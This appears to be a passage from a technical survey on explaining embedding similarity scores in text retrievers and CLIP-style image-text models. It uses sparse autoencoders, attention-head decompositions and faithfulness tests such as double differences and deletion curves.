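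Such a search engine computes its score directly from the features, but it is a different engine from the one that produced the embeddings. On Bouchacourt and Brison's clinical test set, BGE's original embeddings scored 53.1 out of 100 for ranking quality. The same training without the sparsity limit reached 61.9, and sparse versions with k = 128 or 256 kept at least 94% of the non-sparse performance. This improvement is useful for search, but it also means that the features rank documents in a different order from BGE, which is a problem for anyone trying to explain BGE's rankings. The retrained Siamese encoders of Möller and colleagues have the same drawback.

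### Steering as a test

If a feature affects retrieval, changing its activation should change the results. Kang and colleagues took relevant documents, increased the feature that was most active in the query, rebuilt the embeddings and searched again. At the highest setting, the MRR reached 1.0, its maximum. When they instead changed the query, using the feature most active in the relevant documents, results improved up to a point and then got worse.

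Bouchacourt and Brison object that this test is circular, because it uses the relevant documents both to choose the feature and to measure the gain. They are right, since pushing a relevant document towards a query has to raise its rank, whether or not the feature means anything. The test shows that the dictionary contains directions that can raise a relevant document's rank, but not that someone could find the right direction without already knowing which documents are relevant.

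Kang and colleagues also tried queries that can be answered from two angles. For "What is the primary focus of a university education?", increasing a feature named "employment, salary, wages, jobs, bonuses" raised the number of job-related documents in the top five from two to three. Increasing a feature for learning and improvement raised the number of matching documents from three to five. This test avoids the circularity because the expected result follows from the feature's name, but it covers only a handful of examples. Kang and colleagues describe the link between features and retrieval outcomes as correlational.

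### Xetrieval and auxiliary views

An SAE trained on a retriever's embeddings may find only broad features. *Xetrieval* (Cai, Bai and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a question about Marx's theory of profit and a passage about surplus value. An ordinary SAE found two shared features, "Economic theory explanations with conceptual frameworks" and "Detailed explanations of concepts". Neither feature explains why this passage matches the question better than other texts on economics do.

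Their remedy is to look at each document in several versions:

1. A language model, DeepSeek-V3, writes three texts about each of 11,796 training documents: a summary, a description of the document's purpose, and a set of questions and answers. The retriever embeds each text.
2. Three small networks learn to predict these embeddings from the embedding of the document itself. Their outputs are the auxiliary views. For a new document, the networks compute the views directly, so no language model has to write anything.
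3. A single SAE learns one dictionary from the embeddings of queries, documents and the generated texts, with k = 256.
4. The explanation lists every feature that is active in the query and in at least one of the four versions of the document.

For the Marx passage, this gave "Capitalist employment and wage labor", "Surplus value and capitalist profit" and "Prices, wages, and income distribution". The first was active in the original embedding, while the other two were active only in the auxiliary views.

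To find out whether such features affect the retriever's score, Cai and colleagues changed the original document embedding, left the query alone and computed the cosine again. Let Π be the projection onto the space spanned by the chosen feature directions. They either erase that part of the embedding or keep only that part:

erased = d − Π(d − b) and retained = b + Π(d − b).

They did this with the retriever e5-large on seven datasets covering difficult reasoning questions, factual questions, dialogue, news, tweets, news archives and arguments. For each query, they took up to four of the 32 highest-scoring documents. They compared this with an SAE trained only on original embeddings, with the same number of features for every pair. As a further control, they used features that were active in the document but not among the shared ones.

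Erasing Xetrieval's features lowered the similarity on all seven datasets, and by more on average than erasing the ordinary SAE's features. Keeping only Xetrieval's features raised the similarity, again by more than keeping only the ordinary SAE's did. The control had the opposite effect in both cases. These interventions are a better test than steering a reconstructed embedding because they start from the embedding that the retriever scored, including the part that the SAE fails to reconstruct.

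### Are features from an auxiliary view in the score?

The feature "Surplus value and capitalist profit" had an activation of zero in the original embedding of the Marx passage, and the retriever scored that embedding, not the auxiliary views. One could therefore object that Xetrieval explains why the passage is relevant rather than why it got its score.

Cai and colleagues answer that a zero activation does not mean that the direction is absent from the embedding. In the three-direction example, feature 1 has an activation of zero in the document, but the document embedding still has a component of 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 along w₁. Erasing w₁ subtracts 0.21w₁ from the document embedding. Since the query's component along w₁ is 0.8, the dot product falls by 0.21 × 0.8 = 0.168, from 0.368 to 0.200. This is exactly the term that the list of shared features missed, so an auxiliary view in which feature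 1 is active would have identified a real part of the score.

The result on seven datasets makes it likely that this happens in practice, but doesn't prove it for the disputed features. Cai and colleagues erase a whole set of features at once. They choose the set by multiplying each feature's activation in the query by the sum of its activations over the four versions of the document, which favours features that are active in several versions, often including the original. The published results don't separate the features that appear only in an auxiliary view, so the other features could be responsible for most of the effect.

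The comparison also gives Xetrieval two advantages unrelated to auxiliary views. It takes the strongest features from a larger pool, whereas the ordinary SAE must use all its shared features, including weak ones. And erasing directions that together reproduce the query embedding removes the whole score except for a bias term, whatever the document is about. Some of Xetrieval's lead may therefore come from covering the query better. The control with non-shared features can't rule this out, because those features are all inactive in the query. A stricter control would erase the query's strongest features whether or not any version of the document activates them.

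Another result from Cai and colleagues supports the objection. When they ranked by the sum of the original score and the query's similarity to the three auxiliary views, e5-large's average ranking quality rose from 61.5 to 64.2, and on the difficult reasoning questions it rose from 31.5 to 37.9. The small networks compute the views from the original embedding, so the embedding already contained this information in some form, but the original dot product evidently did not make full use of it. A feature that appears only in a view could be part of this unused information.

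For a single feature, the dispute is easy to settle. Erasing direction wⱼ lowers the dot product by

(q·wⱼ)(wⱼ·(d − b)),

which takes two multiplications of vectors that the user already has. If the result is close to zero, the feature doesn't belong in an explanation of the score. These values can't be added up, because overlapping directions count the same part twice. In the three-direction example they are 0.168, 0.168 and 0.20, which sum to 0.536 for a score of 0.368.

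Cai and colleagues also tested steering on whole search tasks. They chose features on 30% of the queries and measured the effect on the other 70%, which avoided the circularity in Kang and colleagues' test. Weakening the chosen features made retrieval worse on most datasets, and strengthening them left it unchanged or improved it. The exception was the collection of tweets. They attributed this to its short texts on many different topics.

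### Large error terms

The error terms sum to q·d − q̂·d̂, which takes one extra dot product to compute. This sum should be small compared with the quantity that the features are meant to explain, which is a strict requirement when that quantity is the gap between two documents' scores. If one document leads by 0.02 and the error terms differ by 0.03, the feature terms alone may give the other document the higher score.

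An SAE can have a small error and still learn poor features, though. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained four types of SAE on artificial data built from 3,200 known directions. When some directions were much more common than others, as in real data, all four types accounted for about 71% of the variance, but three of them recovered only 7–9% of the true directions, nearly all of which were common ones. The TopK type, which Kang and colleagues and Xetrieval use, recovered the most, but still only 43%.

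### Features that change between training runs

SAEs start from random numbers, and a different start can lead to different features. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of SAEs that differed only in their starting numbers. When the SAEs had 131,000 features and were trained on the language model Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features appeared in both runs. TopK SAEs were less consistent than an older type, and larger dictionaries were less consistent than smaller ones. Even a feature with an accurate description can be missing from another run. One whose description scored 0.91 out of 1 for accuracy had no counterpart. Changing the dictionary's size can also change the features. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) reports that 657 of the 1,536 features in one SAE for GPT-2 had no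 close match in an SAE with 768 features.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) report more encouraging results in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2, each with about 16,000 features, and the average feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. Stable features accounted for most of the reconstruction, while unstable ones mostly responded to word fragments, punctuation and the like. The unstable features differed from run to run but together spanned much the same space, so the SAEs seem to have divided that space in different ways.

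Two training runs can divide the same similarity score differently between shared features and pairs of different features. Suppose that the relevant part of the query is (1, 0) and that of the document is (0.6, 0.8), so their dot product is 0.6. If one run learns these two vectors as its directions, the query activates only the first and the document only the second, so the whole 0.6 comes from a pair of different features. If another run learns the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), the document activates both, and the whole 0.6 comes from the first direction, which the query and document share. Both dictionaries reconstruct the embeddings perfectly. It is therefore safer to group features whose directions overlap and add up the contributions of all pairs within each group, which gives 0.6 in both runs.

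All these studies used the internal activations of language models. The inconsistency may be smaller or larger for retrieval embeddings, and training the SAE twice and comparing the explanations would show which.

### Names that fit random dictionaries too

Korznikov and colleagues also tested whether good feature names are evidence that an SAE has learned anything. They fixed part of the SAE at random values and trained only the rest. In one version, every direction had to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. A language model named the features and then used the names to predict which texts would activate them. For one common type of SAE, the predictions were right 90% of the time for the fully trained version and 88% for the version kept near its random directions.

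The names can still be right, because the encoder can learn to activate a feature on a consistent set of texts even when the feature's direction is nearly random. But an accurate name is hardly any evidence that the retriever organises its embeddings around that concept. The partly random SAEs also came close to the trained ones in a test that edits a language model's answers by changing features, so even a successful edit is weaker evidence than it looks.

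Cai and colleagues included a control of this kind. Descriptions of Xetrieval's features predicted activations better than descriptions of features from an ordinary SAE or a completely untrained one. But an untrained SAE is easier to beat than Korznikov and colleagues' partly trained ones. A stricter check would repeat the erasure test on an SAE whose directions are held near random values. If erasing that SAE's shared features lowered the retriever's score just as much, the test would provide little evidence about the concepts in the trained dictionary.

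## Decomposing an image–text score when features differ between modalities

A sparse autoencoder trained on CLIP's image and caption embeddings together often learns one feature for dogs in photographs and a different one for dogs in captions. Suppose a photograph activates the first at 0.8, its caption activates the second at 0.7, and the two features' directions have a cosine of 0.5. If the photograph and caption have no active features in common, a list of shared features is empty, but this pair still contributes 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.28, which could be the whole score. An explanation has to include contributions from pairs of different features, use a feature dictionary that avoids them, or decompose only one of the two embeddings.

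### Features that respond to one modality

Papadimitriou, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting the Linear Structure of Vision-language Model Embedding Spaces*, trained SAEs on embeddings of COCO photographs and captions from four models: CLIP, SigLIP, SigLIP2 and AIMv2. For each feature, they calculated the share of its average activation that came from images, which is 1 for a feature that responds only to images and 0 for one that responds only to text. In all four models, most features were close to 0 or 1. When they weighted the features by how strongly the embeddings used them, almost all the weight was on features close to 0 or 1.

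The most active features are similar from one training run to the next. In SigLIP2, 512 of the 4,096 features accounted for about 99% of the total activation. Across five runs, the similarity between matched features was 0.92 for those 512 but 0.16 for the whole dictionary.

A feature can respond only to images even if its direction does not encode whether an input is an image. Papadimitriou and colleagues also tested how well each direction separates image embeddings from text embeddings, and many did little better than chance, especially in CLIP and AIMv2. This can happen because the SAE keeps only the k strongest features for each input. Suppose a feature needs a score of 0.27 to be among them. If a dog photograph scores 0.30 on the feature's direction and a dog caption scores 0.25, the feature is active only for the photograph.

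To find the features that connect the modalities, Papadimitriou and colleagues compute a bridge score for each image feature i and text feature j:

average(zᵢyⱼ) × (wᵢ·wⱼ),

where z and y are the activations for a matching photograph and caption, and the wᵢ are the directions. This is the average of the terms for different features in the expansion of the dot product, together with the terms for shared ones. Apart from bias terms, the bridge scores add up to the average score of the reconstructed pairs.

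An image feature that is active in nearly every photograph and a text feature that is active in nearly every caption can have a high bridge score without helping to distinguish right captions from wrong ones. Subtracting the same average computed over mismatched pairs would remove most of that effect. Grouping related features also makes sense here, as it does for text retrieval, because one image feature for surfboards was linked to a cluster of text features.

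### One concept with two directions

The cutoff may not be the only cause. Lee, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Concept, Different Directions*, trained one SAE on images and another on text, then compared the directions the two had learned for the same concept. For each of 65 COCO object categories, they found the image feature and the text feature that best picked out the category. The average cosine distance between the two directions was 0.511, a cosine similarity of 0.489 or an angle of about 61 degrees.

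Image and text features would be some distance apart even without a real difference between the modalities, since two SAEs trained on the same data also learn different features. Lee and colleagues found larger distances between image and text features than between features from two image SAEs or two text SAEs, so the result seems sound. However, the "dog" direction in the image SAE may include things that often appear with dogs, such as grass.

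They also prove that if there is any gap between matching image and text embeddings, at least one concept has different directions in the two modalities. The proof assumes that a photograph and its caption contain the same concepts at the same strengths. If photographs also have features that captions lack, such as lighting or cropping, the gap can come from those instead. The measured distances are therefore better evidence than the proof that the directions differ.

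When the directions do differ, forcing the SAE to use one direction for both distorts the explanation. If a concept has strength 1 in both embeddings and its two directions have a cosine of 0.49, its true contribution to the dot product is 0.49. The best single direction lies halfway between the two, and each embedding has a component of about 0.863 along it. The shared feature then contributes 0.863², or 0.745, and the reconstruction errors contribute −0.255. The list of shared features is no longer empty, but it overstates the concept's contribution by about half.

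### Do shared features carry the match?

In *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision–Language Embeddings*, Dhimoïla, Fel and colleagues (2026) assume that a concept present in both modalities should have the same average squared activation in each. To find such concepts, they add a small reward to the SAE's training objective for giving a photograph and its caption similar activations. They trained SAEs with and without this reward on a million embeddings from each of six dual encoders.

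They then measured the ratio of the alignment carried by shared features to that carried by single-modality features, and the loss of retrieval recall after removing the single-modality features:

| | Ratio, ordinary SAE | Ratio, with reward | Recall loss, ordinary SAE | Recall loss, with reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 0.33 | 4.23 | 0.224 | 0.125 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 1.57 | 4.09 | 0.039 | 0.021 |
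| OpenCLIP | 4.07 | 16.02 | 0.037 | 0.018 |
| OpenCLIP-L | 8.74 | 16.58 | 0.001 | 0.000 |
| SigLIP | 1.37 | 2.18 | 0.023 | 0.006 |
| SigLIP2 | 0.71 | 1.48 | 0.007 | −0.006 |

The table supports a weaker claim than the paper's conclusion that shared features carry "the entire cross-modal alignment signal". For SigLIP2, a ratio of 1.48 means that shared features carry about 60% of the alignment, and for the smaller CLIP model, removing the other features still noticeably lowers recall. Removing them from SigLIP2 doesn't lower recall, perhaps because they add about the same amount to every candidate's score and so don't affect the order. If so, an explanation of the gap between two captions' scores could leave them out, but an explanation of a single score would have to include them.

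Dhimoïla and colleagues present their result as contradicting the earlier finding that single-modality features bridge the modalities. But the results from their ordinary SAE for the smaller CLIP model support that finding, because its single-modality features carry three times as much alignment as its shared ones. The two SAEs reconstruct that model's embeddings almost equally well, explaining 86% and 84% of the variance, so the disagreement is largely about which SAE to use.

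The retrieval test also doesn't show that a list of shared features is complete. Dhimoïla and colleagues rebuild each embedding from its shared features and compare the rebuilt embeddings, so the comparison includes overlaps between different shared features, such as "dog" in the photograph and "puppy" in the caption.

### Training a dictionary on matching pairs

Kaushik, Barch and Fanelli (2026), in *Decomposing Multimodal Embedding Spaces with Group-Sparse Autoencoders*, push harder for shared features. Their training works as follows:

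1. Take a matching photograph and caption, and subtract a separate learned bias from each embedding.
2. Compute the activations of both with the same encoder.
3. Hide the same random selection of features for both, so that they have to choose from the same remaining ones.
4. Keep the 32 strongest features of each and reconstruct both embeddings.
5. Add a penalty of Σᵢ √(zᵢ² + yᵢ²) to the reconstruction error.

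The penalty is lower when the two inputs use the same feature. If each input has one active feature, with an activation of 1, the penalty is √2 (about 1.41) when they share that feature and 2 when they don't.

Kaushik and colleagues counted how many features responded to at least one image and at least one caption among 10,000 new pairs. They also classified ImageNet photographs by comparing activations instead of embeddings, which tests the shared-feature term on its own. The percentages of shared features below leave out features that never responded:

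| | Shared features, ordinary SAE | Shared features, new method | ImageNet accuracy, ordinary SAE | ImageNet accuracy, new method | ImageNet accuracy, original embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, SAE trained on COCO | 66% | 85% | 18.9% | 24.7% | 68.6% |
| SigLIP2, SAE trained on CC3M | 46% | 67% | 45.1% | 48.1% | 68.6% |
| AIMv2, SAE trained on CC3M | 82% | 91% | 44.3% | 52.2% | 74.5% |

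With a larger set of captioned images, CC3M, the accuracy for CLIP rose from 30.3% to 37.3%. The method clearly helps, but the shared features still lose much of the model's ability to classify. The percentage of features that are shared also predicts that loss poorly. CLIP, with 85% of its features shared, does far worse than SigLIP2, with 46%, probably because a feature counts as shared even if it responds to a thousand photographs and only one caption.

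Kaushik and colleagues also prove that a split dictionary can be turned into one in which every matching pair shares a feature. Their construction may add one new direction for each pair, so a million pairs could need a million extra directions. The proof therefore doesn't show that a compact dictionary with this property exists.

Lee and colleagues avoid the conflict between sharing and reconstruction by training two separate SAEs. Afterwards, they match each image feature with the text feature whose activations correlate with it most closely over the training pairs, under the rule that each feature has only one partner. They compared this with the other methods on CLIP ViT-B/32, again using only the activations:

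| | ImageNet accuracy | Correct COCO caption ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SAE | 15.7% | 6.1% |
| With the reward of Dhimoïla and colleagues | 13.0% | 4.7% |
| With the group-sparse penalty | 26.6% | 7.1% |
| Two SAEs, matched afterwards | 25.1% | 16.0% |

The matched SAEs had the lowest reconstruction error, and the group-sparse SAE had the highest. Matching features afterwards seems best for explaining a score because it leaves their directions unchanged. The contribution of a matched pair is the product of its two activations and the cosine between its two directions. Lee and colleagues leave out the cosine when they rank captions, so their activation products are not parts of CLIP's score. Pairs of unmatched features also contribute to the score and belong in the total.

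VL-SAE (2025) uses one set of concepts for both modalities but a separate decoder for each. A concept can therefore have different directions for images and text, and the same multiplication by the cosine between directions applies.

All these SAEs explain an existing dual encoder, up to their reconstruction error. *When Structured Sparse Autoencoders Learn Consistent Concepts Across Modalities* (Liao, Yang and Wei, 2026) instead trains a structured SAE on the hidden states of Qwen2.5-VL, which generates text about images. The SAE groups neighbouring patches that attend to each other and encourages each feature to cover a whole group. In layer 5, this raised the share of features with a consistent meaning in images and text by 4.3%. Qwen2.5-VL doesn't produce a dot product of two embeddings, so there is no similarity score to decompose into these features and no loss of zero-shot accuracy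 to compare with the other SAEs. The grouping could help name features in CLIP's image tower, but nothing in it makes the two final embeddings share features.

### Sparse CLIP

Another way to get shared features is to train the encoder to produce them. In *Sparse CLIP*, Qin, Venhoff and colleagues (2026) widened CLIP's final embedding from 768 numbers to 55,296 and applied a ReLU so that no number could be negative. They kept the contrastive loss and used no decoder or reconstruction error. After training on 2.2 billion image–text pairs, an average of about 365 numbers in each embedding (0.66%) were active.

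An ordinary CLIP model's coordinates are arbitrary, but the ReLU largely fixes them, since most rotations would make some coordinates negative. The products of matching coordinates therefore explain the score meaningfully, and they add up to it exactly. None of these products can be negative, so a mismatch can lower the cosine only by adding length to one of the embeddings.

Qin and colleagues applied the modality measure of Papadimitriou and colleagues to a slightly sparser version of the model and found that features responding to both modalities dominated. One feature responded to the word "dog", to photographs of dogs and to dog logos. The cost in accuracy was small and depended on the task:

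| | Ordinary CLIP, same training data | Sparse CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet accuracy | 78.0% | 77.1% |
| Average over six general classification tests | 75.1% | 75.6% |
| Correct COCO image ranked first | 45.5% | 43.7% |
| Correct COCO caption ranked first | 62.7% | 59.9% |

Qin and colleagues suspect that retrieval got worse because the sparse model focuses on the main subject of a picture, while COCO captions often mention several things. The result is still much better than any of the SAEs achieved with shared features alone. But Sparse CLIP is a new model, and they say its insights don't transfer directly to existing CLIP models. Like the retrained Siamese encoders, it suits someone choosing an encoder for a new system.

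### Splitting only the image embedding

For a fixed caption with embedding t, the score t·x is linear in the image embedding x. However we write x as a sum of parts, the score is exactly the sum of the parts' contributions, where each part contributes t·(part). For a cosine, we also divide every part by the length of x.

This solves the problem of features that activate in only one modality. In the opening example, t is 0.7 times the direction for dogs in captions, so the image feature contributes 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.28, even though the caption doesn't activate it. The same method works for any SAE, with the bias and the reconstruction error as additional parts.

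SpLiCE (Bhalla et al., 2024) approximates an image embedding by a nonnegative weighted sum of the text embeddings of a few common words and phrases, so each part already has a name. In *Concepts from Representations*, Gong, Zhang and Dou (2026) use a similar sum but take their concepts from the image encoder. They train an SAE on image embeddings, use a language model to name the SAE's features, and keep names whose text embeddings together reconstruct the image embeddings well. When they discarded the remainder that the sum didn't explain, a CLIP model's zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet was 72.89%, compared with 72.90% for the original embeddings.

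So the named concepts can preserve almost everything the classifier needs. That doesn't prove the names are right, because a large enough set of independent word embeddings can reconstruct any image embedding, whatever the words mean. Text embeddings also cluster in their own cone. A caption about a dog has a fairly high dot product even with the word "invoice", so every named concept gets some credit just for being text. Subtracting the average text embedding from the concepts first reduces this effect.

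### Attention heads, neurons and weight directions

The image tower's structure provides another set of parts. Each layer of a vision transformer adds its output to a running total at the class token, so the final embedding is the sum of the layers' outputs there. Gandelsman and colleagues used this in 2023 to split CLIP's image embedding among attention heads, and found heads that specialise in colours, numbers or locations. They have since traced the effects of individual neurons through the attention heads of later layers. Those effects are already included in the heads' contributions, so adding both would count them twice.

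A single head can still handle many concepts. Gentile, Dall'Asen and colleagues (2026), in *From Weights to Concepts*, therefore split each head's weight matrix by singular value decomposition. The result is a list of directions uᵢ that the head reads from a patch, directions vᵢ that it writes to the class token, and strengths σᵢ. If Aₚ is the attention to patch p and xₚ is that patch's hidden state, direction i of the head contributes

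σᵢ (Σₚ Aₚ xₚ·uᵢ)(vᵢ·t)

to the score, where vᵢ is first mapped into the shared embedding space and the final normalisation counts as a fixed scale. The terms for different patches also show where in the photograph the contribution came from. The split is exact once it includes the biases, the feed-forward layers and the starting value of the class token. However, it credits a late head with information that earlier layers may have computed.

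Gentile and colleagues name each written direction with a few concepts from a large vocabulary, without using any images. In the last layer of one model, the concepts for one direction included "red telephone" and "scarlet reds". Their algorithm favours concepts that resemble those it has already chosen. This makes the names more plausible and easier to read, but they fit the direction somewhat less closely than names from the same algorithm without that preference.

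They tested the names by editing the model. In the Waterbirds dataset, birds appear against backgrounds that don't match their habitat, which misleads models that rely on the background. A language model picked out the directions whose names concerned backgrounds, and Gentile and colleagues set their strengths to zero:

| | Overall accuracy | Accuracy on the worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 73.5% | 47.9% |
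| Random directions removed | 72.0% | 45.1% |
| Whole heads removed, following Gandelsman and colleagues | 81.8% | 68.0% |
| Background directions removed | 82.7% | 70.6% |

This is good evidence that many of the background names are accurate, because removing the same number of random directions made the model worse. The names were less useful for suppressing unsafe content. With unsafe captions as queries, the model retrieved the safe image among its top ten results 29.3% of the time before the edit and 29.5% after.

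### The missing caption side

All one-sided splits treat the caption as a single vector. If a direction for red things contributes 0.05 to the score for "a red car beside a rose", the split can't show whether "red" or "rose" accounts for it. It also can't show that "not" changed the effect of another word. Two captions with the same embedding get the same explanation, even if their words match the picture in different ways.

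Splitting the caption embedding too, for example into the token vectors vₜ from integrated Jacobians, solves this. The result is a table with image components as rows and words as columns. Each entry is the dot product of a word's vₜ with the part of the image embedding that comes from a given head or direction. Each row adds up to that component's contribution to the score with the real caption minus its contribution with a blank one. In the example, the row for red things would divide 0.05, minus the same direction's contribution to the blank caption's score, among "red", "rose" and the other words.

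## What makes a decomposition of a score faithful, and how to test it

An explanation is faithful if it agrees with what the model computes. Researchers test this in different ways, and the same attribution matrix can pass one test and fail another. Möller and colleagues call their attributions faithful because they add up to the score. Baniecki and colleagues consider an explanation faithful if it predicts the scores of masked inputs. Cai and colleagues erase the features that an explanation marks as important and measure how far the score falls. Agreement with boxes that people have drawn around objects measures plausibility, though some papers also count it as evidence of faithfulness.

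### A correct total with every match wrong

Completeness is a single equation, so in a CLIP matrix with 5,880 cells it leaves 5,879 values free. Swapping the columns for "dog" and "ball" gives another complete matrix, in which both matches are wrong. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) gives a simpler example, an explanation that just returns the model's output, which is perfectly faithful but useless.

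The 2023 claim by Möller and colleagues that their attributions are "provably correct" therefore holds only for the total. Integrated Jacobians satisfy a stricter condition, because the vectors they assign to the patches add up, in every coordinate, to the embedding's change from the blank. One set of patch vectors therefore gives a complete matrix for any caption. But swapping the vectors of the dog patch and the ball patch leaves all of these sums unchanged, so we need other evidence to show which features mattered.

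Completeness isn't necessary for an accurate explanation either. In the "not good" example, hiding one word on each side of the full pair gives interactions of 1 and 2 with "bad". Both measurements are correct, but they add up to 3, while the score is 1. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) argues that completeness is too restrictive as a general requirement, and proves that it leads to a contradiction without a specified baseline.

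### The double difference

The four-score calculation of an interaction, also called a double difference, can test the cell for patch i and word j directly. Some illustrative scores:

| | Word j visible | Word j hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Patch i visible | 0.30 | 0.24 |
| Patch i hidden | 0.22 | 0.21 |

The interaction is 0.30 − 0.22 − 0.24 + 0.21 = 0.05. Hiding the patch lowers the score by 0.08 when the word is visible and by 0.03 when it isn't, so only 0.05 of the patch's effect depends on the word. If a matrix wrongly gave this cell 0.08, hiding the patch alone would seem to confirm it. In a dual encoder, the test takes two encodings of the photograph and two of the caption.

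The result holds for one context, here with all the other features visible. Several methods instead report an average over contexts. One of these averages is the Shapley–Taylor index, which Baniecki, Biecek and Fumagalli relate to their meta-attributions. For d features it is

Σ_S 2 / (d · C(d−1, |S|)) × (double difference with only the other features in S visible),

where S runs over all sets of the other features. Adding up the weights by the size of S shows that the average context has only a third of the other features visible. With 70 features, the context with everything else hidden gets 69 times the weight of the context with everything else visible. A Shapley–Taylor value can therefore differ a lot from the double difference at the original input without an error in either. FIxLIP's values are also averages, so a fair test draws contexts with the same p.

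Integrated Jacobians don't average over masked inputs, so a single cell may not match any double difference. For the whole photograph and the whole caption, the double difference is the four-term difference, which the matrix's cells sum to by construction. The informative tests use blocks of intermediate size, such as an object's region and the phrase that names it. We can add up the cells in that block and compare the sum with the double difference for hiding the region and the phrase.

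*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) attributes many failures of explanation methods to people using a method to answer questions it was not designed for. This is a reasonable defence of integrated Jacobians, which guarantee nothing about the effect of deletions. But presenting a large cell as evidence that hiding the word would weaken the match is a claim about deletion, which the double difference can refute.

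### Deletion and insertion curves

Most published tests delete features from only one of the two inputs. In conditional deletion, Moeller and colleagues rank the image patches by attribution, remove them in that order while keeping the caption complete, and compute the area under the curve of scores. A smaller area means the ranking put the influential patches first. Conditional insertion adds patches back in the same order, so a larger area is better. Moeller and colleagues also run both tests on the caption's tokens while keeping the image complete.

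These tests don't measure whether a matrix matches the right patches to the right words, because removing a patch removes its main effect and its interactions with all the words at once. The resulting change in score is closer to a row sum than to any single cell. Two matrices with the same row and column sums therefore produce the same order of removal and the same areas under the curve, even if one of them matches "dog" to the ball.

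The areas should also be compared with those from a random order. For OpenAI's CLIP, a random order of patches gives an area of 20.47 for both deletion and insertion, so an area of 20 would be a poor result on either test. *Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) ranks the internal components of language models. On the benchmark it uses, even a random order scores about 0.25, only because performance recovers from 0 to 1 as the second half of the components is restored.

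Baniecki and colleagues extend the test to both inputs with the area between the insertion and deletion curves. For every size k, they use the explanation to find the set of k features, from either input, with the highest predicted score and the set with the lowest. They run the model on both sets, take the difference between its two actual scores, and add up these differences over all k. A random explanation gets 0. The matrix with the exchanged columns does badly on this test because its best set of two features would contain "dog" and the ball.

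A poor result can have other causes, though. When some features are valuable only together, the best set of ten may not contain the best set of nine, so each size needs its own search. Baniecki and colleagues use a greedy search, which can miss the best set. The area also depends on main effects and on pairs within one input. Baniecki and colleagues suspect this is why Moeller and colleagues' matrices do poorly on it, even though those matrices match words to objects well. A better test of the cells would give every method the same main effects and within-input terms, so that only the cross-input cells differed.

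### Predicting scores and rankings

To measure how well an explanation predicts the model's scores, Baniecki and colleagues draw masks in which each feature is visible with probability p, and compute the rank correlation between the explanation's predictions and those scores. They use this rank version of p-faithfulness because many attribution methods aren't scaled to predict the score itself.

A high rank correlation is weak evidence that a decomposition captures interactions correctly. For the four scores in the table above, a formula with no interaction term could start at 0.21, add 0.03 if the patch is visible, and add 0.01 if the word is. It predicts 0.25 instead of 0.30 when both are visible, but it still ranks all four inputs correctly, so its rank correlation is 1.

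When a method does predict the score itself, its squared error is more informative. A second formula with only main effects, fitted to the same scores, is a useful baseline. If the pair terms don't reduce the error on new masks, the test provides no evidence that they describe the model.

An explanation of a ranking should predict changes in the ranking. Suppose that for the query "cheap flights Oslo", Passage 1 scores 0.02 higher than Passage 2, and an explanation of this gap assigns 0.15 to "Oslo", −0.13 to "cheap" and 0 to "flights". If those values are the effects of deleting the words, deleting "Oslo" should put Passage 2 ahead by 0.13, and deleting "flights" should leave the gap unchanged. When the gap is this small, an explanation can predict both passages' scores to within 0.02 and still get their order wrong.

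### What bounding boxes measure

Pointing accuracy is the share of cases in which the patch with the highest attribution lies inside the box a person drew around the object. Pointing energy is the share of the positive attribution that falls inside the box. Both measure plausibility rather than faithfulness. If CLIP recognises snowboards by the snow, a faithful map has lower pointing energy than one that wrongly highlights the board.

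Moeller and colleagues computed the average energy for each COCO class in an open CLIP model trained on LAION. It ranged from 0.92 for sheep to 0.07 for snowboards. The snowboard figure may be low because the model does not link the word to the board, or because the explainer fails to detect the link. Box size also matters, because a map that is equally positive everywhere has an energy equal to the box's share of the picture, and many snowboards are small.

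Fine-tuning on COCO helps to narrow this down. For the LAION model, it raised the median energy over all COCO objects from 49.4% to 71.1% and the accuracy from 63.3% to 83.2%. Relative to the spread within each class, the gains were largest for horses, benches, giraffes, aeroplanes and clocks. The explainer and the boxes stayed the same, so the model probably accounts for much of the original shortfall, although fine-tuning may also have made the model easier to explain.

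For a particular image of a snowboard, we can compute one double difference for the word and the board, and another for the word and the snow. If the map highlights the snow, but the double difference is large for the board and close to zero for the snow, the explainer has produced a wrong map. If the two values are reversed, the map is right and the model relies on the snow.

Multi-object recognition tests whether an explanation can separate several matches between words and objects. Baniecki and colleagues put four ImageNet photographs into a grid and write a caption that names between one and four of the objects. For each named object, a cell counts as correct if it is positive and links the word to that object's photograph, or negative and links the word to one of the other three. The score is the share of the total absolute value that comes from correct cells.

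A first-order map can't do well on this test when the caption names several objects. It has the same values for every word, so a map with only positive values scores at most 1/2 with two objects and exactly 1/4 with four, whatever it highlights. In the 2026 results of Baniecki, Biecek and Fumagalli, the three common saliency maps for CLIP all score 0.25 with four objects.

The score of 0.25 that both papers give for a random explanation holds only for matrices without negative cells. If negative cells make up a share n of the total absolute value, shuffling the cells gives an expected score of 0.25 + 0.5n. A matrix with n = 0.5 therefore gets 0.5 by chance, so each method needs its own shuffled matrix as a baseline.

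The test also assumes that CLIP matches each word to the right photograph. Baniecki and colleagues acknowledged this in 2025 by calling the expected answers "pseudo ground-truth" and using the test as a sanity check. The 2026 paper describes the method with the highest recognition scores for SigLIP-2 as "the most faithful", which is more than the test can establish. The digit-matching test needs no human boxes, but it makes a similar assumption about what the model learned.

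### Masked inputs and natural replacements

Nearly all of these tests run the model on masked inputs, and its behavior on them may differ from its behavior on real inputs. Günther and colleagues prove, for one simple class of functions, that Shapley values are uninformative about real inputs when two features always have the same value in the data. For example, a model that uses only the first feature and one that uses only the second can agree on every real input. Masking correctly gives all the credit to the first feature in one model and to the second feature in the other, but the models differ only on inputs that never occur.

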